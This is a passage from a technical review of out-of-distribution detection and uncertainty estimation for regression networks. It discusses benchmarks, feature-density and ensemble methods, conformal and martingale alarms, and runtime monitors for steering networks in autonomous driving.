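where μᵢ and σᵢ² are the mean and variance predicted by network i, and μ is the average of the means. The first part measures disagreement between the networks and serves as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty. The second part is noise.

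Disagreement between networks can detect inputs that a single network's distance misses. If a picture of a kitchen lands on the line of familiar features in each of five collapsed networks, all five distances may be close to zero. But the picture may land at a different point on each line, giving predictions as far apart as −12° and 20°. This method works only if the networks disagree, and training them from different starting points doesn't ensure that they will.

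Pequignot, Yeganehparast and colleagues (2020), in *Implicit Variational Inference*, found that diverse parameters need not give diverse predictions. Swapping two hidden neurons, along with their weights, changes a network's parameters but not its output, so two networks can be far apart in parameters and still make identical predictions. The researchers compared three ways to produce a collection of networks: spreading out the parameters, spreading out the predictions, and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow sampling method that served as the reference.

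They measured diversity by entropy, which is higher for a more spread-out distribution and can be negative. On Boston house prices, the method that spreads out parameters had an entropy of 1,564 in parameters and −413 in predictions, while the method that spreads out predictions had 420 and 317. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo was in between on both. On all five datasets in this comparison, ranking the methods by prediction entropy reversed their order by parameter entropy.

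They also trained each method on 120 points in two patches with a gap between them. An ordinary ensemble struggled to show higher uncertainty outside the patches, especially in the gap, and dropout failed to do so. The method that spreads out predictions gave high uncertainty there after 12 seconds of computation, whereas Hamiltonian Monte Carlo took 15 hours. On real tabular data, only the method that spreads out predictions clearly separated OOD inputs from familiar ones.

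The test favoured that method, because Pequignot and colleagues drew the OOD test inputs in the same way as the inputs on which the method makes its networks' predictions differ. They drew both evenly from the range of each variable, which is reasonable for tables with 4 to 16 variables. Camera images made this way would look like television static, and training networks to differ on static may not make them differ on images of snowy roads.

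Orthonormal certificates, which the 2026 survey also describes, force diversity without such inputs. They are a set of functions trained to output zero on the training data, so a nonzero output signals an unfamiliar input. If the functions are linear and perpendicular to each other, the best ones follow the directions in which the training features vary least. The certificates then reproduce the residual score and, like it, fail to detect inputs whose targets fall in gaps in the training range.

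## How well do these measures work on regression data?

In a car, a detector is useful only if the predictions it accepts are more reliable than the ones it rejects. AUROC doesn't measure this difference in reliability. *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?* (Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön, 2023) tests for it on 12 image datasets, each with a single number as the target.

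Six of the datasets are synthetic. Three involve counting cells in microscope images, and three involve predicting the angle of a chair. Each task has one version without a shift, one in which the extremes of the target range are missing from the training data, and one in which the middle is missing. In Cells-Tails, for example, the training images contain 50 to 150 cells and the test images contain 1 to 200.

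The other six datasets contain real images. In five of them, the test images come from a different place, institution or phase of the heartbeat than the training images. The sixth contains brain tumour scans split at random, so its shift is small. One network is trained to measure skin lesions in Austrian images and tested on Australian ones. Another estimates the volume of the heart's left ventricle from ultrasound images. Its training images show the heart at the end of a contraction, and its test images show it just before one, when the ventricle is fuller.

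### Coverage and prediction rate

The network in these tests is a 34-layer ResNet with 512 features. It outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the target, which give a 90% prediction interval of μ ± 1.645σ. Coverage is the share of images whose true target falls inside the interval:

coverage = (number of images with L(x) ≤ y ≤ U(x)) / (number of images)

where L(x) and U(x) are the ends of the interval. Gustafsson and colleagues first correct the intervals on validation images from the training distribution. They measure how far each target lies outside its interval, counting it as negative if it lies inside, and extend both ends of every interval by the 90th percentile of these values. Coverage on the validation images is then 90%, so a lower figure on the test images means that the network is overconfident there.

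They then add selective prediction, scoring each input by either its density under a mixture of four Gaussians or its average distance to the ten nearest training examples. The threshold is the 95% quantile of the validation scores, which requires no OOD images, so the system answers about 95% of inputs if the data distribution has not changed. The prediction rate, the share of test images that the system answers, matters because a detector could achieve good coverage by rejecting nearly everything.

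### Cell counts and heart volumes

Without rejection, five common interval methods all covered close to 90% of the targets on the two unshifted datasets. On Cells-Tails, a single network covered about 54% and an ensemble of five about 59%. No method reached 90% coverage on any of the real datasets.

Rejection with the mixture density nearly solved the problem on all six synthetic datasets but helped only slightly on the real ones. The table compares Cells-Tails with the heart images, and its last row is derived from the other three.

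| | Cell counts | Heart volumes |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage without rejection | 54% | 73% |
| Prediction rate with the mixture | 54% | 71% |
| Coverage on answered images | 89% | 75% |
| Coverage on rejected images | about 13% | about 68% |

On the cell counts, the mixture rejected the right images. It rejected 46% of the test images, and about half of them have counts outside the training range if the counts are evenly spread. On the heart images, it rejected 29%, far more than the 5% expected without a shift, but the intervals for the rejected images were nearly as good as those for the accepted ones.

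The nearest-neighbour score also raised coverage on the synthetic datasets, though by less, possibly because Gustafsson and colleagues measured distance by the angle between feature vectors, which ignores the vectors' lengths. After complete regression collapse, an angle can't distinguish a count of 160 from one of 140. Nobody has checked whether this happened here. Rejecting images with a large predicted σ hardly helped.

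The mixture density combined with an ensemble came closest to 90% coverage on average over the 12 datasets, but it made predictions for the fewest images. Among the five rejection methods compared, those with higher average coverage always had lower prediction rates.

### Why the real images are harder

Gustafsson and colleagues suggest that real images may need a better density model than a simple mixture fitted to the features, but they say the reason is unclear. Fitting more flexible densities to the same 512 features would test this explanation. If it is right, coverage on the images the model makes predictions for should rise at the same prediction rate.

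The heart images give some reason to doubt that a better density would help. It would identify unfamiliar images more accurately, but that raises coverage only if those images are the ones with bad intervals. The network might make the same mistake on nearly every test image, such as underestimating the volume of full ventricles because it was trained on contracted ones. If so, the errors on the accepted images would mostly have the same sign. That would mean the relation between image and target has changed, which a density fitted to the inputs can't correct for.

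The synthetic shifts are also easier to detect in one respect. Counting cells requires features that vary with the number of cells, so a count beyond the training range is likely to push the features outside their usual range too. A different camera or clinic may change the image in ways the features don't capture, and the model's errors can still grow.

### Does feature density track errors?

Postels, Blum and colleagues (2020), in *The Hidden Uncertainty in a Neural Network's Activations*, argued that OOD detection is an insufficient test of epistemic uncertainty. Whether an image comes from a new distribution doesn't depend on the network, so this alone can't determine how well a particular network will handle the image. A good score should therefore rise where the network starts to fail and stay low for changes it handles well.

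Their score is the negative log density of a hidden layer's features z. For regression, they estimate the density of the features given the prediction ŷ with a normalizing flow, estimate the density of the predictions separately, and combine the two:

p(z) = ∫ p(z | ŷ) p(ŷ) dŷ

This includes how common the predicted value is, which a target-conditional distance leaves out.

The main evidence comes from classifiers. Postels and colleagues rotated handwritten digits in steps of 20° and added increasing noise to photographs of house numbers. At each step they compared the network's accuracy with how well the score separated altered images from unaltered ones. Densities from early layers flagged even small changes. Densities from late layers rose more gradually, much like the uncertainty of an ensemble. This compares averages, so it doesn't show that the score identifies the individual images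 the network gets wrong.

Early layers were better at plain OOD detection in many cases, but they could also fail badly. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the density at the first layer had an AUROC of 0.042 for separating house numbers from familiar images, which means it almost always ranked house numbers as more familiar than the training classes. The last layer reached 0.736. Using an earlier layer to avoid regression collapse therefore risks worse OOD detection.

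In another experiment, Postels and colleagues added a term to the training loss that rewarded features from which a second network could rebuild the image. This raised the AUROC but hardly changed accuracy on the altered images. Two networks with the same errors can thus have quite different OOD scores, and we can't tell from the higher AUROC which score predicts error better.

The regression experiment in the main paper uses a toy function of one variable with a gap in its training data. The density score rose in the gap, as did the uncertainty of an ensemble and a Gaussian process. This result is encouraging, but a toy function is very different from camera images.

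Later results are less favourable. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested scores from a single network under gradually increasing shifts and found that those based on the density of hidden features, including the 2020 method, were poorly calibrated. SNGP, which derives its uncertainty from the predictive distribution, did better. *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (2024), which used ImageNet classifiers, found that withholding uncertain predictions helped more on more corrupted images for every method except the Mahalanobis distance.

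### The "wrong questions" argument

Li and colleagues go further and argue that no refinement of these scores will fix them, because having unusual features is not the same as coming from a different distribution. They give the example of dogs whose features fall among those of cats, and they tried to measure how much this problem harms detection.

In one study, researchers trained a linear classifier to tell ImageNet from an OOD dataset, using labelled features from both. Real detectors don't have labelled OOD examples in advance. The researchers counted this classifier's errors as irreducible, because the features don't contain the information needed to separate the two datasets. For their largest network, a transformer pre-trained on internet-scale data, this error was still above 5% on OOD images close to ImageNet.

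"Irreducible" is a little strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary, whereas the Mahalanobis distance draws a closed one. If OOD features surrounded the familiar ones, the distance could separate them perfectly while the linear classifier would do no better than chance. The test is a useful indication of what the features contain, but it doesn't strictly limit how well the distance can separate them.

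A second source of error is that the features may separate OOD images from in-distribution ones, but along unknown directions. Li and colleagues used the OOD images to choose the number of principal directions that gave the Mahalanobis distance its best AUROC, which raised the AUROC by more than ten percentage points on average. But the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others, so one can't choose them before knowing what kind of OOD data the model will receive.

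Their objection to densities is more general. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input x is OOD increases with the ratio

p(x | OOD) / p(x | familiar)

A density model estimates only the denominator of the ratio of OOD density to familiar density. Suppose familiar inputs follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD inputs follow the same Gaussian shifted to a mean of 2. The ratio rises with x, so the best detector flags large values and has an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect density model flags anything far from 0 in either direction, including inputs near −3, where OOD inputs are extremely rare. Its AUROC is 0.86.

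A density model that fits the features better can even be worse at detecting OOD inputs. Li and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture to ImageNet features, then replaced its covariance step by step with one that doesn't depend on the data. At every step, the fit got worse and OOD detection improved. This suggests that better density models alone may not close the gap on Gustafsson and colleagues' real images, although the two experiments measure different things.

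### What defenders can reply

*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) proves that when OOD inputs are spread uniformly, a detector that uses only the density of familiar data has the best possible AUROC. The numerator of the ratio, the OOD density, is then constant, so only the denominator matters. A uniform spread might be a reasonable starting assumption for someone who doesn't know what a car will encounter.

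However, whether a distribution is uniform depends on the coordinates used to describe it. If a feature z is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, its density is the same at z = 0.1 and z = 0.9. But if we describe the same inputs by z², the density is nine times higher at the first point than at the second. The 2025 paper acknowledges that density-based detection depends on the choice of space, and proposes using a learned latent space instead of raw pixels. It's hard to see why real hazards would be uniformly distributed in either space.

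Another reply is that the reliability of the steering angle matters more than the origin of the image. Lu and Ishwaran made a similar case for ignoring changes in irrelevant variables. Li and colleagues partly agree, noting that in many applications it is better to handle a noisy image well than merely to flag it. On this view, a network that maps an overcast road onto a sunny one is working as it should, and a low distance is correct. This reply holds only if the features retain whatever would make the prediction wrong, and the rejected heart images suggest that unusual features and bad predictions can be almost unrelated.

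Defenders can also point out that Li and colleagues' evidence comes from classifiers and generative models. The hardest cases for the classifiers involve new classes, where no available answer is correct, whereas most unfamiliar road images do have a correct steering angle. But regression networks can also lose the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, as many of those in *MOOD* did.

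The critique seems to apply most to using a single feature distance to detect any kind of new input. It applies less to using the distance as one of several checks on a prediction, provided someone has measured whether rejecting predictions with high distances lowers the error.

### PAGER and the analysis of failures

Some researchers therefore try to predict failure directly. *PAGER* (Thiagarajan, Narayanaswamy and colleagues, 2023) combines an uncertainty score with a second score for inputs that don't fit the training data. Both scores come from one network, F. Instead of an input x, F receives a randomly chosen training example r, called the anchor, and the difference x − r. It learns to give the same prediction for x whichever anchor is used.

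For a new input, the spread of predictions over many anchors is the uncertainty. The second score reverses the roles, with the new input as the anchor and a training example, whose target y_r is known, as the input:

score(x) = the largest value, over training examples r, of |y_r − F(x, r − x)|

If the network can't recover known targets from the new input, that input doesn't fit the training data. This error is measurable without knowing the new input's own target.

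PAGER sorts inputs into four levels of risk using both scores. In one test, the network predicted how far CIFAR-10 photographs had been rotated, up to 90°, after training on only part of that range. The table gives the share of inputs in the two lower-risk groups whose errors were among the largest fifth, and the share in the two higher-risk groups whose errors were among the smallest fifth. Random sorting would give about 20% for each.

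| Score | Large errors rated low-risk | Small errors rated high-risk |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty alone | 13.5% | 12.5% |
| Second score alone | 13.2% | 13.1% |
| Both | 10.4% | 5.1% |

Combining the scores mainly reduced false alarms, and PAGER still rated many bad predictions as safe. Thiagarajan and colleagues set the boundaries between groups at percentiles of the test set, so a quarter of the inputs always count as highly uncertain, even when all of them are ordinary. A car would need fixed boundaries. Feature density wasn't one of the two rival methods they tested, so the results don't show whether PAGER would beat a mixture or a nearest-neighbour score.

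Their experiments show that rejecting every unfamiliar input would discard useful predictions. An ordinary network that predicted chair angles explained 97% of the variance within the range of its training targets and 73% outside it. For cell counts, the figures were 88% and 69%. The low coverage on unfamiliar cell counts in the 2023 benchmark was therefore partly due to intervals that were too narrow, even though the predictions still had some value.

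### The 2023 results since then

Newer studies confirm the overconfidence, and some offer partial remedies. *Bayesian Scattering* (Fichera, Ivkovic and colleagues, 2026) reuses the tasks on skin lesions, cell nuclei and wealth from satellite images, with only 1,000 training images each. It replaces learned features with fixed wavelet filters, which respond to patterns at different scales and directions, and feeds their outputs to a Gaussian process. The features can't overfit the training data because training never changes them.

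On the cell nuclei, this method had a typical error of 392 pixels, against 475 for an ensemble of five networks trained from start to finish. The gap was much larger in negative log-likelihood, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. This method scored 0.82 and the ensemble 11.0. A baseline with intervals of constant width scored 1.33, so the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were worse than using the same uncertainty for every image.

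Fixed features don't explain all of this. When Fichera and colleagues trained an ensemble of small networks on the same wavelet features for the skin lesions, its typical error was slightly lower than the Gaussian process's, but its negative log-likelihood was 18.6, compared with about 1.3 for the Gaussian process. Most of the benefit on the skin lesions therefore came from the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty grows with distance. They didn't test rejection, so the contrast between cell counts and heart volumes remains unexplained.

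The broadest recent comparison uses tables of engineering data instead of images. *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift* (Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis, 2026) tested 12 methods on seven datasets. Under a severe shift, such as predicting a power plant's output on days hotter than any in training, average coverage of the 95% intervals fell to between 40% and 75% for the 11 methods that always return a prediction.

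Intervals with high coverage could also be too wide to be useful. On one dataset, a Gaussian process covered every target, but its intervals were twice as wide as the whole target range. For a steering range of 60°, that would be an interval of about 120°. Ensemble intervals were too narrow and covered only 60% of the targets. However, wider intervals tended to go with larger errors (the median rank correlation was 0.65), so interval width could still be useful for deciding which predictions to withhold.

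The twelfth method trains a classifier to separate training inputs from unlabelled inputs collected in the new conditions, and uses the result to give more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new input. If too few resemble it, the interval becomes infinite and the method abstains. This method comes closer to the ratio that Li and colleagues want, but it needs a batch of inputs from the new conditions, which a car doesn't have when it first enters them.

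Under severe shift, this method abstained on 85% of inputs on average, and on 98% where the new inputs lay entirely outside the training range. For concrete older than any in the training data, it made predictions for only about eight inputs per run and covered 67% of them. Abstaining is probably right in such cases, but if a steering model abstained on 98% of inputs, a person or another system would have to steer for most of the drive.

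The distance-based method can't detect a change in the relation between input and target when the inputs resemble the training data. Lawal and colleagues included two such cases, a new engine fault and an air-quality sensor in its first winter. In both, the method covered at least 95% of the inputs for which it gave a prediction, but this coverage wasn't guaranteed.

*Query2Uncertainty* (2026) also provides some evidence from driving. It adjusts the uncertainty of a network that locates objects in three dimensions, using the density of the network's features. Under simulated corruptions, the adjusted uncertainties were consistently better calibrated than those from the same methods without density. When the scenes changed from Boston to Singapore, the gain was clear only for classifying the objects. The geometry of objects differs little between the two cities, so there was less to correct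 in the regression.

### Why results are hard to compare

Studies create their OOD data in very different ways, and the choice can determine the result. Withholding part of the target range, as in Cells-Tails and PAGER, produces a shift that is almost certain to appear in the features. *Advancing Out-of-Distribution Detection via Local Neuroplasticity* (2025) also splits regression data at a threshold on the target, and considers whether such splits let a detector succeed by looking at each input variable separately. Franke and colleagues' neuron-coverage tests added noise to every variable, which is even easier to detect. Data from a new hospital or a new city poses a different kind of problem, and success on one kind of shift is weak evidence of success on the others.

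Choosing thresholds and settings is also difficult. Gustafsson and colleagues used only familiar images to set theirs, whereas Lee and colleagues got their best results by tuning with the same OOD dataset they tested on. Tuning on familiar data keeps the test fair but may not help. In Lawal and colleagues' experiments, improvements on familiar validation data had almost no correlation (0.04) with improvements under severe shift.

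How the familiar data is split also matters. Lawal and colleagues calibrated intervals for engine wear on either whole held-out engines or random rows from all the training engines. One method's coverage on new engines was 96% with held-out engines but 90% with random rows, and in its worst group it fell from 90% to 78%, even without any distribution shift. Random rows are too easy to predict because the model has trained on other rows from the same engines. Neighbouring video frames are at least as similar to each other, so a steering benchmark should hold out whole drives.

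None of the benchmarks discussed here uses steering angle as its target. Studies closer to driving, such as those by Burruss, Cai, Kim and their colleagues, each used their own tasks and measures, so no one can rank their results against each other. A steering version of the 2023 test would need drives recorded in new places and weather, along with the human driver's steering angle. It would also need to set the detector's threshold on separate drives in familiar conditions, and report both the prediction rate and the steering error on the frames the detector accepts.

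## How does a distance become an alarm in a moving vehicle?

A distance of 6.1 is high or low only relative to the distances of ordinary frames, so a monitor has to compare it with those. The monitor also has to wait long enough to rule out a brief, random spike, while still leaving the car time to react.

### Thresholds and conformal p-values

The usual starting point is a calibration set, a collection of familiar frames that played no part in training the network or fitting the distance. The conformal p-value of a new frame is the share of calibration frames that are at least as strange:

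p = (number of calibration frames with a distance at least as large as the new one) / (number of calibration frames)

Suppose there are 20 calibration frames and only one has a distance of 6.1 or more. A new frame with a distance of 6.1 then has a p-value of 1/20 = 0.05. If 12 of the 20 have a distance of 3 or more, a new frame with a distance of 3 has a p-value of 12/20 = 0.6.

A p-value means the same thing for every distance measure. If familiar frames come from the same distribution as the calibration frames, and their order carries no information, about 5% of them get a p-value of 0.05 or less. This guarantee covers only false alarms. Random numbers in place of distances would also satisfy it, even though they can't distinguish unfamiliar frames from familiar ones.

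With 20 calibration frames, no p-value can lie between 0 and 0.05, so very low false alarm rates require very large calibration sets. *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Stocco and Calzana, 2019) avoids this by fitting a gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the scores from familiar driving. In one example, the fitted curve has a mean of 0.038, and 1% of familiar frames should exceed 0.065. The curve gives a threshold for any false alarm rate, but the threshold for a rate as low as one in a million depends on the far tail, where few frames are available to check the fit.

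### A 5% rate at 30 frames per second

At DAVE-2's 30 frames per second, a 5% false alarm rate per frame means 5,400 false alarms an hour. Limiting false alarms to one an hour would require a rate of 1 in 108,000 frames. A threshold that strict is likely to miss many real hazards. When Stocco and Calzana set the false alarm rate below 1%, their monitor raised almost no false alarms but also predicted almost no failures.

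Requiring several strange frames in a row can reduce false alarms. If frames were independent, five in a row with p-values of 0.05 or less would occur about once in 30 hours. The real rate could be far higher because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. For example, an unusual road sign that stays in view for two seconds can produce 60 strange frames in a row.

### Martingales and cumulative sums

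A martingale accumulates evidence in the way a gambler accumulates winnings in a fair game. Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, start from the product

M = product over i of ε · pᵢ^(ε−1)

where ε is a constant between 0 and 1. With ε = 0.5, each p-value multiplies the gambler's capital by 0.5/√p. A p-value of 0.01 multiplies it by 5, a p-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a p-value of 1 halves it. Familiar data give p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, for which the average factor is exactly 1. If the p-values are also independent, the chance that the capital ever reaches 100 times its starting value is at most 1%.

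Cai and Koutsoukos average M over all values of ε, so they don't have to choose one. Ten p-values of 0.5 then give an M of about 0.2, while ten p-values of 0.01 give about 180 million. Because the range is so large, they use the logarithm of M.

A cumulative sum then checks whether M stays high from frame to frame:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + log M_{t−1} − δ)

The alarm sounds when the sum S exceeds a threshold τ. A constant δ is subtracted from the sum at every frame, so isolated strange frames have little effect. In one of Cai and Koutsoukos's settings, δ is 6 and τ is 156. If a frame's M is 180 million, its logarithm is 19, so the frame adds 13 to the sum. Twelve such frames in a row trigger the alarm. If a single such frame raises the sum from zero to 13, two ordinary frames with an M of 0.2 bring it back to zero.

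### Rain and painted lines

Cai and Koutsoukos tested two monitors on an emergency braking system in the CARLA simulator. One uses a variational autoencoder to reconstruct each frame N times from different random codes. The N reconstruction errors give N p-values, from which the monitor computes M and then the cumulative sum.

The other monitor, deep support vector data description (SVDD), trains a separate network to map every familiar image close to one fixed point, and uses an image's squared distance from that point as its score. Although there is only one centre, training should pull images of sharp turns towards it too, which training a steering network does not do. Each frame gives one p-value, so M is calculated over the last N frames, and the alarm sounds when log M passes a threshold.

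Neither monitor uses independent p-values. All N rebuilds come from the same frame, so their p-values tend to be high or low together, and successive frames in a window look alike. The theoretical limit on false alarms therefore doesn't apply, and Cai and Koutsoukos set the thresholds by a simple search.

In the test, a car approached a stationary one at 90 to 100 km/h from about 100 metres away, and its camera captured 20 frames per second. The simulator's rain setting never exceeded 20 in the training data but did in 92 of the 200 test drives. In one of these, the network misjudged the distance by almost 11 metres and the car crashed. The calibration set had 2,040 images. For each N, the table gives the setting with the fewest false alarms, with ties broken by the shorter delay.

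| Monitor | N | False alarms in 108 familiar drives | Average delay in frames | Time per frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder | 5 | 0 | 19.8 | 19 ms |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 0 | 18.7 | 37 ms |
| Autoencoder | 20 | 0 | 18.5 | 75 ms |
| SVDD | 5 | 1 | 20.9 | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 10 | 0 | 17.8 | 2 ms |
| SVDD | 20 | 0 | 13.3 | 2 ms |

Both monitors detected all 92 rainy drives. Frames arrive every 50 milliseconds, so the shortest delay in the table, 13.3 frames, is about two thirds of a second. A car at 95 km/h covers about 18 metres in that time. The autoencoder with N = 20 could not process frames as fast as they arrived, although Cai and Koutsoukos describe the method as real-time.

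The absence of false alarms in 108 drives is weaker evidence than the number of drives suggests, because a typical drive lasted about seven seconds and all of them together lasted about 13 minutes. A monitor that averaged 14 false alarms an hour would still have a 5% chance of raising none in that time.

The second test used a network that steers, accelerates and brakes directly from camera images. Black lines painted on the road caused crashes in 69 of 105 drives, and the monitors raised an alarm in all 105. Every drive contained lines, so the test couldn't measure the false alarm rate. The alarm also didn't distinguish the 69 drives that ended in a crash from the 36 that didn't.

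### Switching to a second controller

In *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021) connected an alarm to a simulated car's controls. DAVE-2 steers the car in CARLA until the monitor flags the images as OOD, and then the simulator's autopilot takes over.

Ramakrishna and colleagues' monitor uses an autoencoder that describes each frame by 30 latent variables, each with a Gaussian distribution. A variable's score is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of its distribution from a standard Gaussian, which grows with the squared distance of the variable's mean from zero. The monitor averages the scores of five variables that respond strongly to rain or brightness and converts the average to a p-value. It then computes a martingale over the last 20 frames and applies a cumulative sum.

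They also set separate alarms on the variable that responds most to rain and the one that responds most to brightness. In heavy rain, the main alarm and the rain alarm both sounded. On a road missing from the training data, only the main alarm sounded, which correctly suggested that something other than rain or brightness had changed. This information could help determine how the car should respond.

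The average delay was 12.6 frames, or almost a second at 13 frames per second. The test car moved at 0.5 metres per second, so it travelled half a metre in that time. At 30 miles per hour it would have travelled 13 metres. The monitor took 74 milliseconds per frame on one processor core, just within the 77 milliseconds available. Using all 30 variables took about 400 milliseconds.

The monitor's F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 97% on the scenes used to measure robustness. (The paper swaps the formulas for precision and recall with each other, but this doesn't affect F1.) However, the backup controller was unrealistically good because it was an autopilot that navigates with information from inside the simulator. A real car would need a second controller that doesn't fail under the same conditions as the first. Ramakrishna and colleagues suggest one that uses radar or lidar.

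The length of the delay depends on the frame rate. In a small test on real street images, the monitor missed the first five of 70 unfamiliar frames while evidence built up, then flagged the other 65. The camera recorded two frames per second, so the delay was two and a half seconds.

### Does the warning come before the car leaves its lane?

For steering, a warning before the car leaves the road matters more than a prompt alarm about rain. Three related studies measured such warnings in Udacity's driving simulator, at speeds up to about 30 miles per hour. In all three, the networks drove the simulated car and the researchers scored the recordings afterwards, so the alarms did not affect the driving.

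Stocco and Calzana's monitor, SelfOracle, reconstructs each camera image with an autoencoder and averages the error over recent frames. They tested it with three steering networks on three tracks, in varying darkness, rain, snow and fog. They counted a warning only if it came more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road.

With the threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, SelfOracle predicted 405 of 526 failures, or 77%. It raised false alarms in 4.6% of the three-second windows of normal driving, or roughly once a minute. (The paper's introduction gives 1%, but the detailed results for this setting give 4.6%.) With the threshold set for a 1% false alarm rate, it predicted 56% of failures, and false alarms fell to 0.2% of windows, or about one every 25 minutes.

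In changed weather, the 5% setting produced 1,027 false alarms alongside the 405 correct warnings. Some of the false alarms may have been reasonable, since the car can survive dangerous conditions. But some correct warnings may have been luck, because a monitor that reacts to bad weather will often sound before a crash in bad weather. Stocco and Calzana caution similarly about their finding that predictions worked almost as well six seconds ahead.

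DeepRoad, the comparison method, is the only one in these studies that measures distances between image features. It takes features from a network trained on ImageNet, reduces them to three numbers, and averages the distances to the nearest 500 of 3,000 training images. It predicted only 33% of failures, with false alarms in 5.4% of normal windows. This poor result doesn't settle whether feature distance works, because reducing the features to three numbers discards most of their information and the network was not trained to steer.

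A monitor that uses only the camera image has trouble predicting failures when a badly trained network drives on an ordinary road. *ThirdEye* (Stocco, Nunes and colleagues, 2022) therefore monitors the steering network itself. It maps how strongly each pixel affects the steering angle, and one version scores how this map changes from frame to frame. That version predicted 99% of 349 failures, and SelfOracle predicted 86%. Two thirds of the failures came from deliberately flawed copies of DAVE-2 driving in sunshine.

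Taking the maximum of the scores within each second worked much better than averaging them. It raised ThirdEye's F3 score, which combines precision and recall but gives recall more weight, from 61 to 85. Averaging protects against single odd frames, but it can hide brief signs of trouble.

In *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024) compared both monitors with ensembles of DAVE-2 networks and with dropout at test time, using 265 failures. In the table, recall is the share of these failures that were predicted, and the first three columns are averages over warnings given one, two and three seconds before a failure.

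| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | Recall three seconds ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96% | 94% | 94 | 84% |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78% | 94% | 90 | 84% |
| Dropout, 32 samples | 37% | 92% | 76 | 83% |
| SelfOracle | 60% | 79% | 75 | 64% |
| ThirdEye | 24% | 88% | 66 | 82% |

The ensembles did best. The smaller one took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle, and ThirdEye was about a hundred times slower than the ensembles.

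ThirdEye ranks below SelfOracle here, with an F3 of 66 against 75, but ranked well above it in 2022, with 85 against 57, on failures from the same collection of recordings. Grewal and colleagues used different window lengths and picked the best of several thresholds for each monitor, so a gap of ten or twenty points may come from these choices rather than the monitors. The ensembles' high precision is also based on little normal driving, with one recorded simulation for each of the three groups of failures.

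The recordings came from earlier work, so the networks in the ensembles were not the ones driving. When an ensemble disagrees about a recording of a flawed network's driving, the cause may be unfamiliar views as the car drifts out of position, since the disagreement can't measure the driving network's uncertainty. If so, a distance in the features of a sound steering network might give the same warning, but Grewal and colleagues did not test this.

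### Distances between whole datasets

Sikar and Garcez (2024), in *Evaluation of autonomous systems under data distribution shifts*, measure the distance between the whole training set and the whole test set. They argue that a system is safe only up to a certain amount of shift, beyond which it should stop or hand control to a person. They propose finding this limit by experiment, and use a toy computer vision example to show that accuracy depends on the shift.

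One common distance of this kind is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. Suppose the predicted angle is within 5° of straight ahead in 60% of training frames but only 35% of frames on today's road. The statistic for the absolute angle is then at least 0.25, which reflects a change in the proportion of bends that image-by-image distances miss.

Such a distance needs many frames to be reliable. Even with 300 independent frames, a gap of 0.08 or more arises by chance about one time in twenty. Collecting 300 frames takes ten seconds at 30 frames per second, and a reliable measurement takes much longer because neighbouring frames are so similar. The method therefore suits gradual changes, such as a new season, better than sudden ones, such as a bank of fog.

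A limit found for one kind of shift may also be wrong for another. For example, blur and darkness could move images equally far from the training data but affect steering very differently.

*Explorations of the Softmax Space* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and Weyde, 2025), a later paper on classifiers, returns to individual inputs. It averages the class probabilities of all correct predictions in each class and measures how far a new prediction is from this average. The threshold is the smallest distance of any known wrong prediction. This rule accepts no known error, but a single wrong prediction near the average would make it reject nearly everything. To apply the rule to steering, someone would first have to decide how large an error counts as wrong.

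### Slowing down, stopping or handing over

The right response to an alarm depends on how much time is left. Grewal and colleagues consider three seconds enough to avoid a failure in their simulator, and a car travelling at 30 miles per hour covers 40 metres in that time. At 95 km/h, firm braking at 6 metres per second squared takes 4.4 seconds and 58 metres to stop the car, plus the distance covered before the alarm.

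Slowing down is the mildest response to an alarm, and if the alarm is false, the car loses only a little time. But slowing down can make steering worse, as it did for the Donkey Car network trained on fast driving, so the car needs a steering network that also works at low speed.

Stopping worked for the model car with a prototype network, but a real car that stops in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. Handing over control requires a driver who is ready to take it, and a driver who gets a false alarm every minute will probably start to ignore the alarms.

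A false alarm does less harm when the response is mild, so it makes sense for the car to slow down at a low distance threshold and stop only at a higher one. None of the simulator studies described here tested this. A test would have to let the alarms slow and stop the car, then count the crashes, including any caused by the slowing or stopping.

### What safety standards ask of a monitor

SOTIF (ISO/PAS 21448), a standard on the safety of a vehicle's intended function, addresses failures that occur without any broken part. According to Stocco and colleagues, it requires measures to reduce the risk from external conditions that were unknown during training, such as unusual weather, and from flaws in the network itself, such as inadequate training. Distance-based detection mainly addresses the risk from unknown conditions.

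Hodge and colleagues make a similar distinction using the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is supposed to work. For steering, snow may be outside this domain, while a hairpin may be inside it but rare in the training data. A distance monitor might detect both. But the network may also have learned an ordinary bend badly despite plenty of examples. The monitor can miss this because the bend's features can closely match those in the training data, so it can't be the only safeguard.

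Developers usually justify such a system with a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the system is safe enough for a stated use. According to Hodge and colleagues, each learned component needs safety requirements derived from the hazards it could contribute to, and independent testers should verify that the trained model meets them. In use, the system must keep checking that it meets its requirements and log any violation. The developers must also specify what happens after an alert, including the immediate action, the impact assessment and the fix for the cause.

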